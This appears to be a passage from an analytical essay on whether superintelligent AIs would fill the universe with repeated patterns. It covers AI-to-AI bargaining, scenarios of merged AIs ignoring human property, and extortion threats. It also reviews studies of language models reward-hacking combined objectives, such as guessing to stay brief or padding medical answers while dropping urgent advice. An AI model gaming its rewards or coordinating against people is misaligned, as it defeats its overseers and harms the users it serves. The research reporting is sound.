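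In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld extends compromise to agents that can never meet. He begins with a game in which 20 people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between taking $5 and giving $2 to each of the other 19. Each person gets $5 more by taking the money, whatever the others do. But because they think alike, they will probably all make the same choice, and they get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all take. He argues that if the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike, they should help achieve one another's goals for the same reason.

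Oesterheld concludes that all these agents should maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with no extra weight for their own. Suppose two agents in similar positions can each produce either 100 points for themselves or 101 for the other. If both favour their own goals even slightly, they may each settle for 100 when both could have had 101. Oesterheld is moderately confident that biased weights always waste something, but he hasn't proved it. Impartial weights are also difficult to choose, because counting everyone equally requires a common unit for measuring what different agents want.

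If several AIs compromise by maximizing the sum of their goals, every AI's goals count, but if those goals are linear, the AIs could still all build the same pattern. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* points out that a common policy could include instructions that depend on available resources, so different places need not look alike.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines when trade would let people with different moral views each get nearly all the value they hope for. In one example, most people want a pleasant future by ordinary standards and a minority wants the greatest possible total of well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would be close to their ideal. Groups can also share the same resources, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom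 create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals, and advanced technology could make the contracts unbreakable.

Forethought is much less hopeful about compromise between two views that are both linear in resources and don't discount the future. The best outcome under each view would be its own exact pattern everywhere, and an object designed for one would probably be almost worthless under the other. People whose views seem close may even have less to trade than people whose views are further apart. For example, two people who want to fill the world with worship of different gods can't easily combine their plans, but either could make a deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

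Even a trade that satisfies nearly everyone can leave little variety. If the minority in the Milky Way example wanted paperclips instead of well-being, the majority could still have the Milky Way, but every other galaxy would be full of paperclips.

Threats could spoil even good deals. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Forethought warns that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to extortion. If suffering counts for more than happiness, threats carried out with even a small fraction of resources could cancel most of the good in the future. A 2022 post listed on LessWrong proposes a "threat-resistant" bargaining rule, but the AIs would have to agree to use it.

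### Whether people would have a seat

Humans built one of the two AIs in Alexander's story, but neither AI's goals include anything for humans. The AIs could turn everyone on Earth into office supplies under a 60–40 agreement that exactly reflected their relative power. Tomasik accepts that power determines such bargains, even if we feel strongly that everyone deserves an equal say.

People might get something if they could still cause trouble. Suppose they would certainly lose a war against the AIs but could first destroy or delay the use of a billionth of the resources within the AIs' reach. With linear goals, the Nash solution would give people half of that billionth, which would be plenty. But the AIs might instead offer people barely more than they would get by fighting. The AIs would also have to keep their promise after people could no longer cause trouble, and people could hardly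 verify that they would by reading a superintelligence's code.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested relying on law. If robots keep peace among themselves with the same laws they use with us, people could live comfortably on their property, like retired people in a rich foreign country. The robots would be reluctant to rob us because that would weaken the laws protecting them from one another. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post that quotes Hanson, replies that AIs able to merge their utility functions wouldn't need laws to keep the peace. A merged AI could ignore human property rights without putting its own property at risk.

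The same post points out that other AIs would have little reason to merge with an AI that people can correct or shut down, because its owners might later change its goal. The AIs most likely to represent people could therefore be left out of the most profitable deals. Its sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes how many copies of one AI, all obedient to the same person, could avoid this problem by running large parts of the economy together without merging any goals. This would keep a human in charge, but perhaps only one, and Forethought worries about such a concentration of power because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values.

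It would help people if at least one powerful AI cared about them, because it could trade distant galaxies for the Earth. But an AI with no interest in people might then threaten them to extract concessions from the one that cared. People would therefore also need an agreement that ruled out such threats.

People control the computers, factories and laws that AIs now depend on, so they could insist on a guarantee before handing over that control. Tomasik thinks the best time to divide the universe is before anyone starts to settle it. Forethought adds that an early bargain may suit modest wants better than one made later, when everyone is already rich and wants more for its own sake. An early guarantee would protect people only if the AIs were built so that they, and any successors they merged into, had to honour it.

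Alexander suggests that powerful superintelligences might give weaker ones extra weight in a compromise, because they would want the same treatment if they had turned out weak themselves. Oesterheld similarly argues for helping agents who can never return the favour, as long as they reason about cooperation in the same way. An AI that reasoned differently would not have this motive, and Issawiki notes that some superintelligences might never come to reason like this, however often they modified themselves. It is also unclear who would count as a party to the compromise. Counting every individual would let a species increase its share by breeding. If only superintelligences counted, and most civilizations had made AIs with the wrong goals, the compromise would mostly serve those goals.

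## What people and present AI systems show

Nobody has observed a superintelligence choosing how to use a galaxy, so the evidence so far comes from people and language models. Each piece is relevant to only part of the argument about repetition.

### Cheap pleasures and varied lives

People are the only known minds that have many drives and keep inventing better ways to satisfy them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sucralose, an artificial sweetener that satisfies our evolved liking for sugar but contains no energy (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*). One gram of sucralose can replace about 600 grams of sugar as a sweetener.

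Other animals have similar weaknesses. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial object that gets a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red stick with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Some male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles. In each case, something much simpler than the natural object satisfies the drive at least as well.

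However, people who can buy sucralose still want full meals. As societies have grown richer, people have mostly used the money to do more kinds of thing, and a large supermarket sells tens of thousands of products. Repetition is easier to see further back in the supply chain, because people seem to standardize the things they merely use while keeping variety in what they experience. Wheat, rice and maize provide about half of the calories people eat. Farmed poultry outweigh all wild birds, so someone who cared mainly about wild birds might think humanity's goal was to produce as many chickens as possible. Shoppers can still choose between curry, soup and nuggets, though all three may come from nearly identical chickens.

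### Where human variety comes from

Whether an AI would live as varied a life as we do depends on what makes our lives varied. Boredom is part of the reason. People eat more when a meal has several flavours, because they tire of one flavour before they are full. Yudkowsky warned in an essay on boredom that an AI might lack this drive. But a person who never got bored would still switch between eating, sleeping and seeing friends, because hunger, tiredness and loneliness each fade once satisfied. They might just eat the same stew every night and enjoy the same joke every time.

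The desire for status makes people change things that already work. Once everyone can afford a fashionable coat, it no longer impresses anybody, so people who want to impress others buy a different one. This could continue forever, but only while there are rivals to impress, and an AI that controlled everything would have none.

Because people differ, a group of them creates variety even if no individual wants it. If each of a hundred villagers ate only a favourite dish, the village might still cook a hundred different dishes, whereas a hundred copies of one AI would probably all cook the same dish.

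People may also live varied lives because they lack the power to do otherwise. Nobody has been able to turn the world into their favourite thing, and other people would try to stop anyone who started. Addiction suggests what more powerful technology could do, since some people give up work, friends and food for a single drug. But most people who try addictive drugs don't do this, and many addicts want to stop, so addiction is a poor guide to what a person would choose based on all their drives together.

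Billionaires are a better test, because they can afford far more than they need. They could spend everything on whatever gives them the most pleasure per dollar, but they tend to buy a mix of things, such as houses, paintings and football clubs. But their fortunes are tiny compared with a galaxy, and this variety might not last at that scale. The AI with 99 modest goals and one greedy one also pursued a variety of things until it had far more resources than the modest goals could use.

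All four explanations are probably partly right. An AI with humanlike drives that fade when satisfied would share one source of human variety, even if it were alone and all-powerful. The human case is therefore some evidence that such an AI would do several kinds of things, but it provides almost no evidence about what the AI would do with the surplus.

### Adding a second reward

Researchers can't add a drive to a person and observe the result, but they often add objectives when they train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores are objectives of the training process, and the model may not have any of them as goals. Experiments with several scores can therefore show what optimization does with many objectives, but not what the trained model would do if it had power.

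Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*). One reward measured how closely the words of the model's reply matched a person's, and another measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They estimated quality by averaging several other measures of the text. When they trained on either reward alone, estimated quality rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

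The point where quality began to fall also changed when Moskovitz and colleagues considered both rewards together. They got their best results by raising each reward to that point and holding it there, which resembles replacing linear goals with saturating ones. Setting the targets 10% too high made the results worse.

Many developers now use a method called GRPO, in which a model writes a group of answers to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that this method favours whichever reward varies most. If answers differ by up to ten points for style but only one for accuracy, training will mostly improve style. The paper proposes rescaling the rewards so that they vary equally. But rewards can also differ in difficulty. *COPO* (2025) describes a model that gets one reward for correct answers and another for formatting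 them properly. The model quickly learns the formatting, which is easier, and neglects the reasoning.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that rescaling doesn't solve this second problem. They used two rewards, one for being correct and one for being brief. Asked for the remainder after dividing 46⁹²⁵ by 21, a model trained only for correctness worked through the problem and got the right answer, 4. A model trained on the sum of both rewards answered 1, with no working.

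Training can favor guesses over careful answers because guesses can earn more total reward. Suppose careful answers are correct 91% of the time but brief only 10% of the time, while guesses are always brief but correct only 10% of the time. If each quality earns one point, careful answers average 1.01 points and guesses average 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of GRPO, the model will end up guessing under any rule that treats two such rewards alike, even if it starts out favoring careful answers.

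Most of the failed runs in these experiments settled on a single trick. Rewarding fast programs, for instance, led a model to write programs that exited immediately without solving anything. Giving the second reward less weight only delayed the collapse. Methods that constrain the rewards, which Moskovitz and colleagues had recommended, also greatly reduced accuracy.

Li and colleagues got much better results by rewarding brevity only when an answer was correct. Under this rule, the careful strategy still averages 1.01 points if its brief answers are all correct, while guessing averages only 0.2. In one model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the rule raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22% to 58%. The model's answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness.

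### Dozens of criteria at once

A model with two rewards is very different from a mind with a hundred drives. Rubrics are a closer comparison. Developers use these checklists to score answers to questions with no single right answer, and another AI model usually does the checking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions, each with a checklist of about 26 criteria. AI judges using the checklists preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklists, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by about one point but reduced factual accuracy by almost one and conciseness by nearly three.

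About 90% of the weight in these checklists went to including something, such as a fact or a warning. Much less went to avoiding mistakes or irrelevant material, perhaps because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model exploited this imbalance, though they haven't shown that it caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more direct test, which kept the same criteria but changed how the reward combined them. The table shows results for a medical model with 4 billion parameters. Coverage is the model's score on checklists like those used in training, and appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether a patient can easily find the advice to seek emergency care.

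| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that cancel a group's credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

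When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Before training, the researchers had edited the untrained model's answers to check whether the reward encouraged such replies. Mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore leave out the important advice and still increase its reward by adding something trivial.

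Grouping the criteria makes that trade less attractive. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model independently meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. If the criteria are scored separately and added up, raising any of these rates by ten percentage points increases the average score by the same amount. If the model gets credit only when it meets all three, the same improvement increases the average score nine times as much on the third criterion as on either of the others. This resembles maximizing the product of an AI's scores on its goals, because a high score on one goal can't make up for a zero on another.

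Grouping reduced the damage but didn't remove it. The reward was still the sum of the groups' scores, so extra material could still increase it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training.

Summing criteria doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in ordinary dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers leave the explanation open, but suggest that models trained on writing may blend new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

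These experiments are good evidence that adding objectives doesn't by itself stop an optimizer from exploiting the easiest ones. They are weaker evidence for tiling. The brevity reward produced a small repeated pattern, but the medical checklists produced long, cluttered answers because mentioning more things was easy. As in the earlier arithmetic, an optimizer's output depends on what its objectives measure and how the reward combines them.

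### One river, many models

Language models can be repetitive in ordinary use too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also used a program to score how similar texts were, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. They grouped each model's answers to each prompt, and in 79% of these groups the average similarity was above 0.8.

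Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected new answers from 15 models and re-examined some of the original data. They found one very common metaphor for time, a river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in about 80% of the new answers and 90% of the original ones they examined. Weaving appeared in only about 3% of those original answers. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried, so they exaggerate how repetitive models are in general.

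They also argue that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it seems. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is typically about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt usually score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, such as when one describes time as a river and the other as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with about 61% of pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models still seem repetitive, but less so than the first comparison suggested.

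Nobody has shown that people would do better on this test. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Different instructions can make the answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But more answers were also impossible to classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could have been due to chance.

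Developers can also train models to produce more varied answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward for finding different solutions to reasoning problems. The reward is capped and given only for correct solutions, so that the model won't sacrifice correctness for variety.

Conversations between copies of the same model can narrow as they go on. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model in May 2025, describes conversations in which two copies could talk about anything. At least nine in ten of these conversations soon turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity or similar spiritual themes, sometimes with Sanskrit, emoji or near silence. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this.

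### Why narrow answers need not mean narrow goals

Repeated river metaphors or talk of cosmic unity aren't necessarily an early version of tiling, because a model can give narrow answers without having narrow goals. Suppose 60% of the writers a model learned from compared time to a river, and the other 40% used a hundred different images. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will give the river every time, even though it may be able to produce the other hundred images and have no goal that counts against them. Each conversation usually starts afresh, with no record that the model has already given the same answer to a thousand people.

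Feedback could explain the spiritual conversations. If both copies tend to reply slightly more mystically than the message they received, a small bias can grow large over thirty turns, even if neither has a goal of discussing cosmic unity. Varied output doesn't prove varied goals either, since a paperclip maximizer would write a thousand very different poems if doing so produced more paperclips.

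Some researchers try to measure a model's preferences more directly by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues did this with hundreds of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They then fitted a utility function to the choices, in which a larger difference in utility between two outcomes predicts a more consistent choice between them. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent values.

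Coherence of this kind isn't automatic. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its preferences would be circular a quarter of the time, and no utility function can reproduce circular preferences. But a coherent ranking could also come from imitating a consistent character, or from following a simple rule such as saving the most lives.

The test can also miss when a model doesn't respond sensibly to amounts. A model might always prefer curing a disease to building a park, but not prefer two parks to one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test that rewrites outcomes from *Utility Engineering* in seven versions, each better than the last in one important respect. A model whose values fit together should prefer the better version each time.

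Putting numbers on preferences is harder still. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a kettle, they should be willing to add $10 to swap the kettle for the lamp. The models' answers were too inconsistent for one utility function to summarize. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own.

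Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it performs. They first asked seven models to choose between political policies, and between saving lives from different countries, religions and animal species. Utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted about 94% of the others, which supports the finding that models can rank outcomes consistently.

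The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each pair of tasks, one prompt said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked highly, and the other offered something it had ranked low. AI judges compared 8,400 pairs without knowing which outcome each piece was written for. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

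The models did better work when told to try hard, winning 76.8% of comparisons. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and that work won 61.2% of comparisons. Work for a competition whose sponsor promised to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor.

So a consequence could affect the models' work, but their own rankings of ordinary outcomes didn't. This makes it unlikely that, at least while writing, the models were trying to maximize the utility functions that fitted their choices. Shard theory may explain this, since it holds that values may be active in some situations and not others. The models also had little reason to believe that anyone would fund the outcomes, so a model working on a long project with real consequences might behave differently.

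We couldn't tell whether an AI would fill the universe with one pattern just from knowing that its utility function was perfectly coherent. The function might have one term or a thousand, and we can't infer how those terms behave at enormous scales from the AI's choices among ordinary outcomes. Two AIs could make the same choices about parks, policies and saving lives, even though one would be satisfied with a thousand parks and the other would want a galaxy full of them.
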